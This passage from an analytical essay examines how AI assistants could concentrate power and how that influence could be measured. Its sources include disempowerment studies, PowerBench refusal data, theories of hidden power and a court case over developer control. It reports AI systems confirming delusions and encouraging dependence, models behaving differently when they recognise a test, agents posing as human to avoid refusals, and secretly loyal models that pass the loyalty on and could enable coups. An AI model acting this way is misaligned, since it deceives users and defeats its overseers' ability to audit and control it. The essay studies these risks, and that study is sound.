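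A transcript rarely shows a user's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly graded the potential for each kind of disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. They also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written for her.

| Kind of potential | What counts as severe | Share of conversations that are severe | Share with signs that it happened |
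|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions across areas of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

The figures in the last column are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with about 5 per cent for health and below 1 per cent for software development, which made up roughly 40 per cent of use. In a typical case of action distortion, a user repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and sent Claude's wording unchanged.

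The rates are per conversation, so the share of users affected could be large or small. If every user had 1,000 conversations a year, each with an independent 0.076 per cent chance of severe reality distortion, more than half of users would have at least one such conversation. If a few people accounted for most of these conversations, the share would be far smaller. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts for privacy reasons, so they couldn't tell which case was closer to the truth.

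An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the grading. More than 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Because the rates are so low, occasional confusion between "moderate" and "severe" could change the result considerably.

The three counts differ in how closely they measure influence. Action distortion is the closest to the reliance rate, because its grade depends on how much the user delegates. Reality distortion depends on whether the AI's statements are accurate, so a user who believes everything an honest assistant tells her gets the grade "none". As in the example of the kindly master, her grade would change only after the assistant began to mislead her. None of the counts compares what the user did with what she would have done if Claude had answered differently.

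Oberman assumes that users rate an assistant more highly when they rely on it. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. They also tested a model trained to predict which answers people prefer, and it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. An assistant trained on approval could therefore learn to encourage dependence. But people who choose to rate a conversation may not be typical, and something else these conversations shared might explain the approval.

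The share of these same rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know whether it rose because of changes in the models, the users or the kind of person who leaves ratings.

### Unequal access to AI

If everyone had equally good AI, much of its influence might cancel out. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when people have unequal access to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It distinguishes availability (whether a person can use an agent at all), quality (how capable, fast and reliable the agent is, and which tools it can use) and quantity (how many agents the person can run).

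An AI agent is available to someone only if they have the right to use it, can afford it and know how to use it. Several ordinary agents may outperform one excellent agent, but the gains shrink when the agents are too alike. Sharp and colleagues think agents differ from earlier technologies because a rich user can direct something like a workforce, and because one person's agent may negotiate against another's. They also describe how cheap agents could help people who can't afford a lawyer or an accountant. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure which effect is larger.

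The persuasion experiments provide some evidence that the firms with the most chips don't automatically have the most persuasive AI, and that a small group could build a competitive one. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model with ten times as much computing power made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size but with different later training were 3.5 points apart. Special training raised a small free model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. If small groups can build such models, persuasive ability spreads to more actors, including people with worse intentions. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

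The test of humanlike speed supports the opposite conclusion. If volume and speed make AI persuasive, a rich campaign could buy more of both and reach many more people at once.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

None of these experiments compares companies with governments, universities and the public. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes to do so. It starts from Dahl's view of power as a relation between two actors, A and B, and describes A's power over B by six dimensions:

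- **Bases**, the resources A can draw on, such as data or money.
- **Means**, the ways A can use those resources, such as passing a law or funding research.
- **Scope**, the aspects of B's behaviour that A can affect.
- **Degree**, how far A can change the probability of each response. This is Dahl's M.
- **Cost to A** of exerting influence.
- **Cost to B**, which the paper describes in one place as the cost of complying and in another as the cost of refusing.

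A high cost to B of refusing strengthens A's power, as Harsanyi argued, while a high cost of complying gives B more reason to resist. Anyone building the index would have to choose which of these costs to use before giving it a weight.

The proposal would profile the power that academia, civil society, the technology sector and government each have over the others. Kim and colleagues think a single number for an actor's total power would be futile, because the dimensions of power may not be comparable. They leave open whether to add up an actor's power over several others. A panel of experts would choose the indicators over several rounds of anonymous questionnaires, and the weights would be set later.

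An invented example shows how much the weights could matter. Suppose a technology firm scores 0.9 for bases and 0.3 for degree, while a government scores 0.4 for bases and 0.7 for degree.

| Actor | Equal weights | Bases 0.4, degree 0.6 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology firm | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Government | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The firm is ahead only under the first method. Moving a tenth of the weight from resources to influence puts the government ahead, and so does multiplying the scores instead of adding them. Combining the scores also risks counting the same power more than once, because a firm's money pays for its means, which determine its degree of influence.

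The 2025 paper sets out a framework but doesn't calculate the index for any actor. Its illustrative conclusion that the technology sector is gaining power rests mainly on trends in resources, such as falling hardware costs and rising investment. Publishing the six dimensions separately would probably be more useful than combining them, because readers could see whether a change came from a firm's money or from its ability to make others do things.

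Concentration of use is easier to calculate. Martorell and colleagues looked up each of the 24 language models in their PowerBench test to find its share of requests over 30 days on OpenRouter, a service used mainly by developers. GPT-5.6 Luna had 40 per cent, and the effective number of models was 5.3. The effective number of companies could be lower, since one company can own several of the models. The calculation leaves out use of the ChatGPT and Gemini apps, and every model outside the 24.

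### Which power-seeking requests models refuse

The remaining evidence concerns what models do when a user asks for help gaining power. Martorell and colleagues wrote 576 such requests. Each is a single message that ends by asking for help and mentions no illegal means. The requests vary in the kind of power at stake (such as wealth, status or legal standing), the setting, the number of people affected, and whether the user is a newcomer, established or dominant. Another 192 requests, such as ones for dark fiction, don't shift anyone's power but might still make a model refuse.

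Another AI model read each answer and counted it as a refusal if it contained nothing substantive that advanced the user's goal. Partial help after a warning counted as help. The score therefore measures willingness to help, regardless of how good the help is.

| Request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
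| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Control requests | 20.3% |

Refusal rates for the three kinds of power-shifting request followed this order in all 24 models. The refusal rate for requests to take power from others rose from 13.8 per cent when the target was one person to 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society. Individual models' overall refusal rates for power-shifting requests ranged from 1.0 to 35.1 per cent.

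The result most relevant to concentration is that the models refused users who already had power slightly more often. Across all power-shifting requests, the odds of refusal rose by about a third with each step in the user's position, from newcomer to established to dominant. The evidence is fairly weak, because the effect wasn't detectable within any one kind of request.

When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for every kind of power-shifting request and rose by less for the control requests. An agent could avoid this by pretending to be human. Models were also more willing to help people from other countries take power from Americans than the reverse, but they slightly favoured American users when nobody would lose power. American and Chinese models showed the same pattern. The differences were small, at most 1.7 percentage points when comparing America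 and its allies with China and its allies.

The language of a request had little effect on the average refusal rate. Martorell and colleagues translated the requests into seven other languages, and the average refusal rates for the eight languages differed by at most five percentage points. Individual models' refusal rates varied considerably by language, but which languages had higher rates differed between models, so the differences mostly cancelled out.

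The effect of such a bias on the distribution of power depends partly on whether users can switch to another model. If each model independently refused 23.6 per cent of requests to take power from others, two models would both refuse a request 5.6 per cent of the time, and three models would all refuse it 1.3 per cent of the time. The true figures are probably higher, because models tend to refuse the same requests. Switching can offset one model's bias against a language, unless most people use that model, but not a bias that all models share, like the one against AI agents.

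Concentrated use can turn one model's quirk into a bias that affects many users. When Martorell and colleagues weighted the models by their use on OpenRouter, refusals of requests to take power from others were more common in Hindi and French than in English. This difference largely disappeared when they removed GPT-5.6 Luna.

Every model ran with its reasoning switched off, and only its first answer was recorded. In a preliminary test on eight models, switching reasoning on lowered the refusal rate. A persistent user might also get help on a second attempt, so the refusal rates are better for comparing models than for estimating how much help people get.

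### From influence to concentrated power

Influence becomes concentrated power only when one actor can direct it, it reaches many people on matters that affect them, and those people cannot undo it. None of these studies demonstrates all three conditions.

The search experiment did not measure effects beyond clicks. A website that loses 42 per cent of its clicks may close, leaving searchers with fewer choices and Google with fewer rivals, or it may find customers through other channels. Finding out which happens would require following businesses for years after their ranking changes.

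The persuasion experiments put one persuader in each conversation. In an election, both sides would have AI, and a voter might hear from both on the same day. If the two effects cancelled out, the winner would depend on other factors, such as which side could reach more people. If the first conversation made people harder to persuade in the second, whoever owned the assistant that people already use would have a large advantage. An experiment could test this by giving each participant two opposing AI persuaders and varying their order and quality.

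Jones and colleagues tested trust in an adviser on questions with correct answers. It is still unknown whether someone who trusts an assistant on physics will also follow its advice on how to vote. A firm would need trust to carry over in this way to turn useful advice into political influence.

In the Claude conversations, some users clearly gave up control, but another party gained power over them only if it could direct what Claude told them. Sharma and colleagues didn't vary Claude's answers, so their data can't show whether the power these users lost went to Anthropic or to nobody.

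Nobody has calculated the Power Disparity Index yet, and once somebody does, it would need to be tested against real disputes. If the index is accurate, a technology company that scores higher than a government should win more often when the two want different laws.

PowerBench does not measure what happens after the model agrees to help. A user who gets a plan for displacing her manager may ignore it, try it and fail, or succeed when she would have done so without it. Researchers could measure the effect of the help in student elections or a bargaining exercise. They would give a random half of the candidates or negotiators an assistant that helps them and the other half one that refuses, then compare how often each group wins.

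## When influence cannot be observed

Experiments on search results and petitions worked because researchers changed what people saw and recorded what those people did next. Most influence leaves no such record. A firm may never use the power it has, or other people may give way in advance because they expect the firm to react. The firm may also keep a question from coming up, or shape what people want so that nobody objects. In each case, the ordinary data can look the same as if the firm had no influence.

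### Advice that never changes

Suppose the firm always recommends clinic A, ε = 0.8, and residents are equally likely to want either clinic. The mutual information between advice and choice is then 0, even though a resident follows the firm's advice in four out of five decisions.

Her own measured control is about 0.11 bits, up from 0.03 under random advice, but she has gained nothing except a more predictable adviser. The figures move steadily as the advice becomes more one-sided:

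| Recommendations for A | Choices of A | Firm's influence, in bits | Resident's control, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 89% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 90% | 0 | 0.11 |

In every row, switching the recommendation from A to B would lower her chance of going to A by 0.8. The worst-case definition of freedom from influence counts this unused power, but nobody can calculate it from the records of a firm that has only recommended A. Those records would look the same if every resident ignored the assistant and 90 per cent wanted A.

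### Complying in advance

The political scientist Carl Friedrich described a "rule of anticipated reactions" in 1937. A senior official at the British Foreign Office had told him that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich thought the official had overlooked most of the public's influence. The staff discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to each move, and so avoided moves they would have had to reverse. Friedrich concluded that even one visible reversal suggests much wider influence. In 1953, Herbert Simon took up the problem of measuring such influence, which is difficult because the response comes before the action that would explain it, and often that action never comes.

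Suppose the town council is considering a fee on AI assistants. The council would gain 1 from the fee and lose 4 if the firm retaliated, so it proposes the fee only if it puts the chance of retaliation below a quarter. If the chance is 0.2, the council proposes the fee and the firm retaliates one time in five. If the chance is 0.9, the council never proposes the fee, so the firm never retaliates. An analyst who counted acts of retaliation would conclude that the firm was weaker in the second case.

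In *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*, the sociologists Samuel and Zelditch (1986) try to explain a pattern they believed they had seen in many relationships, in which the same resources produce more compliance as power becomes established, while demands, threats and penalties become rarer. They add that people form expectations from other people's reports, from experience with similar actors, and from tradition. A town council might therefore defer to an AI firm that has never punished anybody, because the council has heard that another firm punished a town.

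### Questions that nobody raises

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied decisions on redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven. He counted who got proposals adopted or blocked, and found that different people prevailed in each area. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz objected that this method misses people who stop proposals from being considered. They later defined a "nondecision" as a decision that suppresses a challenge to the decision-maker's interests, if possible before anyone has voiced it. An assistant that never mentions that residents could ask for a third clinic would have a similar effect, even if nobody at the firm had thought about it.

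The best-known evidence comes from Matthew Crenson's 1971 research on air pollution, which Lukes (2021) discusses at length in *Power* (first published in 1974). Gary and East Chicago are neighbouring cities in Indiana that had similar populations and were equally polluted. East Chicago passed pollution controls in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962. Gary depended on one company, US Steel, while East Chicago had several steel firms. US Steel hardly took part in the debate over controls. One campaigner remembered its executives agreeing that pollution was terrible and then doing nothing, and he wished there had been a fight. Crenson also interviewed leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

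The two cities differed in other ways, including the strength of their party organisations, so the comparison can't isolate the company's influence. Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited* raises the more basic objection that steelworkers might have accepted dirty air to protect their jobs. Lukes sets this possibility aside by assuming that clean air would not have cost jobs. But a worker who kept quiet to protect her job may still have been responding to US Steel's power. That depends on whether the company would have cut jobs because pollution controls made the mill unprofitable or to punish the city.

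### Shaping what people want

Lukes objected that Bachrach and Baratz still looked for power only where people had grievances. In his view, the most effective use of power is to prevent grievances by shaping what people believe and want, so that they accept their position as natural or can't imagine another.

Suppose half the town's residents originally wanted clinic A, and years of praise from the assistant have raised that share to 90 per cent. Residents no longer ask for advice, so ε = 0 and changing today's recommendation would have no effect. Every resident goes to the clinic she wants. By the measures of influence and control, the firm therefore has no power over anyone's choice, even though 90 per cent of residents go to A, the same share as when the firm was steering them.

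The assistant might also have told them, truthfully, that A has shorter waits. Lukes is torn over whether persuading someone with good reasons is a form of power, since the persuader changes what she does but she accepts the reasons for herself. To decide whether a want is a person's own, he would ask what she would choose if she were relatively independent of the party that may have shaped it. The test is sensible, but an auditor would need to find people who are relatively independent of the assistant, and most of a town's residents may have been using it for years.

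### Can anyone test for hidden power?

Dahl's defenders, known as pluralists because they found power spread among many groups, thought such claims were untestable. Nelson Polsby pointed out that for every event there are infinitely many things that didn't happen. If residents haven't asked for a third clinic, a park or a lower tax, an outsider can choose whichever omission suits his theory. Raymond Wolfinger added that when people don't act as a theory of their interests predicts, either somebody has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and their behaviour doesn't show which.

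Bachrach and Baratz conceded that where they could find no grievance, open or hidden, they saw no way to tell real agreement from enforced agreement, and they suggested leaving the problem to a philosopher. In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) complained that the idea of a nondecision had not become a useful analytic tool, partly because it did not separate covert control from the general bias of a political system.

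Lukes replied that power isn't necessarily absent just because it is hard to demonstrate. To say that A has power over B is to make a claim about what B would otherwise have done. In an open conflict, B has said what she wants, which indicates what she would have done. Without a conflict, the analyst has to find other evidence of this and identify how A prevented it. This seems right, and it puts a burden on people who suspect hidden power. An auditor who can't meet that burden should report the influence as unknown, not as zero.

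Baldwin argues that the quarrel was mostly about methods of measurement, since Dahl's general concept already covered control of the agenda and of people's beliefs. Dahl's critics had attacked one of the six practical measures in *Who Governs?*. But Dahl did change his definition in 1976, after his former student Jack Nagel proposed an alternative in a 1975 book. Nagel had earlier criticised how Dahl's definition treated anticipated reactions. His alternative treated power as a causal relation between an actor's preferences and an outcome, so an actor can have power without doing anything.

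To apply the definition to the council, we ask what would happen if the firm stopped minding the fee. If the chance of a proposal would rise from 0.1 to 0.6, the firm's power over the proposal is 0.5, even though the firm stays silent either way. This clearly improves on counting acts, but it is harder to test. An experimenter can set a recommendation by hand but can't set a firm's preferences, and the council responds to what it believes about those preferences anyway. The definition also leaves out influence that nobody wants. An assistant that sent most of the town to clinic A because of a quirk in its training would have no power under this definition, even though it could ruin clinic B.

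An actor can also get what it prefers without causing it. *Power and luck* (2012) explains Brian Barry's distinction between luck, the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness, the amount by which trying raises that probability. If the firm wants residents to choose A and half of them would do so anyway, its luck is 0.5 and its decisiveness is 0.4. If 95 per cent would choose A anyway, its luck is 0.95 and its decisiveness is only 0.04. If only 5 per cent would, its decisiveness is 0.76. Barry therefore measures power by the range of unfavourable preferences over which an actor is decisive. That range cannot be observed if the firm operates only in towns where most residents would choose A anyway.

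### Randomising what the system does

The most direct remedy is to change some of the advice at random. Suppose the firm handles 10,000 requests and recommends B in 100 of them, chosen by lottery. If about 10 per cent of those 100 residents go to A, compared with 90 per cent of the rest, the estimated effect is 0.8, with a margin of error of about 0.06. Changing 1 per cent of the recommendations is therefore enough to detect influence that was zero when measured by mutual information.

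The test requires control over the system, or a tool between it and the user, like the browser extension in the search experiment. It also requires a B that is safe to recommend. Nobody could ethically test how many patients would follow dangerous advice, which is the influence that matters most for a worst-case measure.

Even a perfect test on users misses people who comply in advance. Suppose clinic A pays the firm a commission because it fears losing its recommendation. The clinic pays no matter how the lottery treats each resident, so comparing residents can't detect the payment. A regulator would have to randomise what the clinics expect, for instance by giving some of them a binding guarantee that their ranking won't change for two years, and see which ones stop paying.

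Experiments can also partly reveal hidden agendas and changed wishes. The assistant could mention a third clinic to a random half of residents, and researchers could ask a year later what each half wants. But this only works if someone has already thought of the third clinic. And a test on a few voters can't show what would happen if the firm changed its advice to all voters, because parties and newspapers would react to a change that large.

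### Outages and updates

An accident can serve as an experiment. If the assistant fails for a day and the share of residents choosing A falls from 0.9 to 0.5, its advice had raised that share by 0.4. Researchers can use such natural experiments without the firm's cooperation if they have good records and a reason to think that the timing of the failure was unrelated to what residents wanted that day.

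During an outage, people lose this assistant but may still use another, so their choices may not show what they would do without any AI assistant. If 60 per cent of residents turned to an equally trusted rival that also recommended A, the share choosing A would fall only to 0.74, and the assistant would appear to add 0.16. Residents who can wait may also put off their decision until the service returns, which would leave mainly people with urgent problems or little attachment to the assistant among those who still choose that day.

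Updates can reveal the effect of different advice, especially if the firm releases them in one place before another. Suppose an update makes the assistant recommend B, and A's share falls from 0.90 to 0.05 in towns with the update. In towns without it, A's share falls from 0.90 to 0.85 over the same weeks because a popular doctor has left. Subtracting this fall of 0.05 from the fall of 0.85 in the updated towns gives an effect of 0.80. This works only if A's share would have changed by the same amount in both groups of towns without the update, and if the update changed nothing else that matters, but a new version of a chatbot usually changes its tone, speed and accuracy together.

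Lukes looks for natural experiments on hidden power in "abnormal times", when the powerful lose some of their control. He cites the Czechs' behaviour in 1968, when the state relaxed its control, and the losses the Catholic Church suffered once the French Revolution had cut it off from the faithful. He also considers India's caste system, which outsiders sometimes took for a genuine consensus. Lower castes often took opportunities to rise, and many Untouchables converted to religions that promised equality. Lukes admits that evidence like this is never conclusive. People freed from one influence usually come under another, so their behaviour afterwards doesn't simply reveal what they wanted before.

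### Simulations and internal records

Researchers can use simulations to test policies that nobody should try on real people. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues recommend simulating risks to institutions before they occur. They are concerned about effects that tests of a single model miss. For example, one AI-written comment on a proposed regulation may be harmless and within the rules, but a million could overwhelm the officials who have to read them.

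A simulation's results are only as good as its rules for how people behave. Simulated residents may trust a bad assistant for years if they never find out that they went to the wrong clinic, but their trust may collapse if they find out the next day, as it did in the trust experiments when participants saw the correct answers. Modellers should therefore check a simulation against a real randomised test before relying on it for more extreme cases. A simulation also can't show a response that its modellers left out, such as residents setting up their own directory of clinics.

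Auditors with access to a firm's internal records can avoid some of this guesswork. The firm may already have run the experiment that outsiders want. Its instructions to the assistant, contracts with clinics and rejected designs would show which alternatives it considered. Auditors usually need a legal power to demand access and enough staff to read the records. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend decision records, among other measures, but they also describe "unauditable authority", in which opacity, the large number of decisions and barriers to access together defeat oversight.

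The firm's records will rarely show why a councillor dropped her proposal before telling anybody. Her own notes or an interview might, if she admits she was afraid. The firm's records also may not show control that somebody has hidden inside the model.

### Upper and lower bounds

Outsiders often have only the logs, in which case they can still work out a range. If w is the share of residents who would choose A by themselves, the share who choose it under constant advice is ε + (1 − ε)w. Setting this to 0.9 gives

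ε = (0.9 − w)/(1 − w).

If w could be anything up to 0.9, ε could be anything from 0 to 0.9. If surveys show that w is between 0.4 and 0.6, ε must be between 0.75 and 0.83. This approach, which economists call partial identification, replaces one doubtful number with the full range that the data and stated assumptions allow.

The formula assumes that residents either obey or ignore the advice. Without that assumption, the analyst knows only that 90 per cent choose A when they hear "A". If all residents would choose A after hearing "B", switching the advice from B to A lowers the probability that a resident chooses A by 0.1. If none would, it raises the probability by 0.9. More records of the same advice wouldn't narrow this range. Assuming that nobody chooses A only because they heard "B" raises the lower bound from −0.1 to 0.

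Wide ranges are still useful because they show who has to provide evidence. If a regulator acts on the lower bound, a firm that shares no data will seem harmless. If the regulator assumes the firm's influence is 0.9 until evidence shows otherwise, a firm with less influence has a reason to run the randomised test and publish the result. However, the range is only as reliable as its assumptions. If the assistant had already changed what residents wanted before the survey, 0.75 to 0.83 would be the right range for ε but would leave out most of the firm's influence.

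### When the world without AI disappears

All these methods work best for influence that acts quickly. Over ten years, it becomes harder to compare the town with one that has no assistant, because the assistant changes what the town would be like without it.

Suppose the assistant picks the right clinic for a resident 90 per cent of the time. When she first gets it, she can pick the right clinic herself 80 per cent of the time, so the assistant improves her chances by 10 percentage points. After ten years without practice, she can do so only 60 per cent of the time. An analyst who then switches the assistant off for a week will find that it improves her chances by 30 percentage points. The assistant seems three times as valuable, but only because she has become worse at choosing.

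Institutions adapt as well. Clinics may stop answering the telephone, and the town may stop printing a directory. Switching the assistant off then leaves the town without an assistant or a directory, which isn't what it would have become if nobody had built the assistant. Comparing the town with its past doesn't help much either, because its doctors, diseases and residents have changed.

Researchers could keep the assistant out of a few towns from the start. That would preserve those residents' skills, but regional hospitals and insurers would still reorganise around the majority who use AI, so the towns would gradually stop being a fair comparison. Testing people's unaided skills now and every year after would be cheaper and probably more useful. The tests would at least show how much of an apparent benefit comes from lost skill.

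Power may also concentrate slowly without anyone planning it, which leaves no one to investigate. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of informal notes, distinguishes unplanned concentration from cases where an actor deliberately seeks power. If each clinic closes its telephone line to save money, the town becomes dependent on the firm, but there will be no memo recording a decision to make it so.

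### Measures that people can game

Publishing a measure gives powerful actors a reason to hold power in forms the measure doesn't count. Suppose a regulator limits the mutual information between an assistant's advice and its users' choices to 0.1 bits. At ε = 0.8, a firm that recommends the two clinics equally often breaks the rule, with 0.53 bits. The easiest way to comply would be to favour one clinic almost always, since recommending A 96 per cent of the time lowers the mutual information to 0.09 bits.

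Other measures have similar gaps. A limit on explicit recommendations would encourage firms to steer users through the order of a list, or by leaving things out. If a regulator counted companies, a firm could split its assistant among five subsidiaries with identical instructions and raise the effective number of actors from 1 to 5. If the regulator counted public victories, as Dahl did in New Haven, a company could keep its score low by never fighting anything openly, as US Steel did.

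A measure of what the firm could do, such as the effect of switching from A to B, is harder to game because favouring A more consistently doesn't lower it. But the firm could still argue over which alternatives belong on the list, or behave differently when it recognises a test. Regulators could use several measures at once and keep the timing and subject of some tests secret. They would have to publish the methods and results afterwards so that the firm could challenge the findings, but other firms would learn a little more from each publication about what regulators look for.

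## When influence is exercised through machines

Suppose a resident uses an AI assistant provided by her health insurer, which runs it on a model rented from an AI developer. She asks where to get a sore knee treated, and the assistant recommends clinic A. The chat log could look the same whatever led to that recommendation. The developer may have trained the model to prefer large clinics such as A. The insurer may have told the assistant to favour A because it is cheap. The resident may have mentioned that she hates driving. Or the model may have a quirk that none of them knows about.

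An analyst can calculate Dahl's difference M for each party by changing what that party does and holding the others fixed. Suppose the assistant obeys the insurer unless the developer trains it to do otherwise. At ε = 0.8, the insurer and the developer can each change the resident's chance of going to A by 0.8. These influences overlap, so adding them to get 1.6 would be a mistake. The developer's influence is more secure because the developer can reduce the insurer's to zero, while the insurer can escape the developer's only by changing supplier.

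If the developer, the insurer and the resident all want her to go to A, an auditor can't tell from the recommendation whom the assistant serves, and learns more from cases where they disagree. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reviews models in which several principals, the parties on whose behalf an agent acts, pay the same agent. When their interests are fairly close, they share the agent's costs, and each does at least as well as if it controlled the agent alone. When their interests are nearly opposed, they bid against each other, and one principal ends up paying for everything. Nobody pays a language model this way, but control over an assistant could also look shared until a conflict arises, and the resident probably has the fewest resources to compete for it.

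### Channel, actor or environment

An analyst who wants a concentration score has to decide where to put the assistant's influence. It can be a channel for somebody else's influence, an actor with influence of its own, or part of the environment, like the weather. Suppose each of the five residents uses a separate copy of the assistant to choose a clinic, with ε = 0.8:

| Treatment of the assistant | Effective number of actors | Residents' total influence |
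|---|---|---|
| Channel for the resident who uses it | 5 | 5 |
| Channel for the firm | 1.5 | 1 |
| Five actors, one for each copy | 7.4 | 1 |
| Part of the environment | 5 | 1 |

The first and last rows have the same concentration score, although residents fully control their choices in one and have lost four-fifths of that control in the other. Treating every copy as an actor makes power look more widely spread than it would be with no assistant.

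The assistant is a channel for whoever can change what it does. If nobody can, and it gives the same answer whatever happens, it is part of the environment, like a list of clinics painted on a wall. A system that nobody can redirect, but that changes how it tries to persuade residents when they ignore it, is better treated as an actor.

### Delegation games

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study what happens when each principal hands over all decisions to one agent of their own. A delegation game lists what each agent can do and gives every outcome a score for each agent and a separate score for each principal.

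In one example, two self-driving cars choose between an autobahn and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 if it has the autobahn to itself and 2 if it has the beachfront to itself. If both cars take the autobahn, each scores 3, and if both take the beachfront, each scores 0. The autobahn is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and average 3. They would average 4 if one took the beachfront. The passengers may care about other things, such as the view.

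Four measures, each from 0 to 1, cover different things that can go wrong. Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's, from 0 if they are opposite to 1 if they are identical. Individual capability is how far an agent gets from its worst possible result towards its best, given what the others do. If the other car is on the beachfront, a car that picks its road at random averages 3 out of a possible 6, so its capability is 0.5. Collective alignment is how closely the agents' preferences match the interests of the group. Collective capability is how much the agents gain by cooperating. Two fully capable cars have a collective capability of 0 if they always meet on the autobahn and 1 if they always split up.

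Sourbut and colleagues prove that principals can lose almost all the gains from cooperation even when every agent is perfectly aligned and perfectly capable. In simulations of random games, the principals did better on average as each of the four measures rose.

These measures are useful to someone studying power mainly because they separate causes that look alike from outside. A resident who wanted clinic B but ended up at A has lost control of her choice, perhaps because her assistant preferred A, because it made a mistake with the booking, or because a neighbour's assistant took the last place at B. Only the first cause suggests that somebody else might be steering her.

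Alignment doesn't measure influence, because it compares two fixed sets of preferences. An assistant that would recommend A to anybody is perfectly aligned with a resident who wants A. Whether she controls it depends on what it would do if she changed her mind. The alignment score can also be a poor guide to outcomes. Suppose a resident scores three clinics 2, 1 and 0. An assistant that swaps her second and third choices would still send her to her favourite, but with the version of the measure that Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments, it scores 0.5, the same as an assistant that has no preference among the clinics.

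Setting the scale of the agents' preferences can also give someone power, which individual alignment does not measure. Suppose two residents want the last appointment equally, but one assistant scores it 10 for its client and the other scores it 1. Assistants that cooperate to get the highest total will give the appointment to the first resident. Whoever set the scales decided this outcome, even though both assistants are perfectly aligned with their clients.

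*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) shows that delegating shrinks a principal's menu to the actions she can get her agent to take. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) examines when a principal should delegate if she is unsure what the agent believes. Delegating every decision makes sense only if she would defer completely to the agent's expectations, but delegating in a particular context requires much less. Commercial chatbots usually have several principals, a case that Sourbut and colleagues left to future work.

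### Three brands and one developer

Now suppose three of the town's residents let AI assistants vote on their behalf, each using a different brand, while the other two cast their own votes. If each brand counts as a separate actor, there are five equal actors, including the two residents. But if one developer supplies all three brands and can direct how their assistants vote, it has a majority and the effective number of actors is 1. If it can direct only two of the three assistants, the effective number is 3.

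The developer can have a large influence even if the assistants don't always follow it. If each assistant independently follows the developer with probability 0.8, and otherwise votes for A or B at random, the developer can change the probability that A wins by 0.84.

The count depends on what the developer *could* do, because it includes unused influence. That influence may not appear in the voting record, so the evidence has to come from the technical and contractual arrangements, or from tests that work on unused power.

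American courts examined such arrangements in 2026, after the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A department memo warned that the company could disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found no evidence that it had the technical means to do so. Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down the deployed models, and could not see what the department asked them. The models didn't change by themselves, and to update one, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the department and cloud providers tested before approving it. The company's ban on using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare was in the contract only, with no technical means of enforcement.

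Anthropic has more influence over the commercial version, where its safeguards can detect some activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. A developer's influence can therefore differ between customers who use closely related models.

The judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. In September, another court voted two to one to uphold a designation made under a different rule. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised, and that a bad motive wasn't necessary. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, had pointed out at the hearing that the department would need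 a new model within months, and that the new model would be totally different.

The two opinions addressed different legal questions, but they also illustrate different kinds of influence. A developer may be unable to change the copy a customer is using but still decide what the next one will be like. If Alder, Birch and Cedar each hold a fixed copy of the developer's model, there are five actors in this week's vote, but there might be only one after the next update. A count of actors should therefore be dated, and an auditor should find out whether each brand can refuse an update, test a new version itself and change supplier in time for the next vote.

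### Concealed loyalty

Even good records of ownership and access would not show whose interests a model serves if somebody had built a hidden loyalty into it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that AI systems could appear to serve the public or their owners while secretly advancing the interests of a small group. An entire AI workforce could come from a few compromised systems, which could pass the loyalty on to the systems they help to build. If all the assistants in a town were secretly loyal to one party, a register of their owners might show five independent firms when there was really one actor.

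Any measure of influence based on formal ownership can be wrong, because an AI system may obey someone other than the owner entitled to direct it. Testing before adoption helps less than usual, since a disloyal system might behave well until the decision that matters. Forethought recommends auditing the models, their training data and the code used to train them, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers. The providers also have to build their models independently, because buying the same compromised model under three brands offers no more protection than buying it under one.

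### Acting alike without a command

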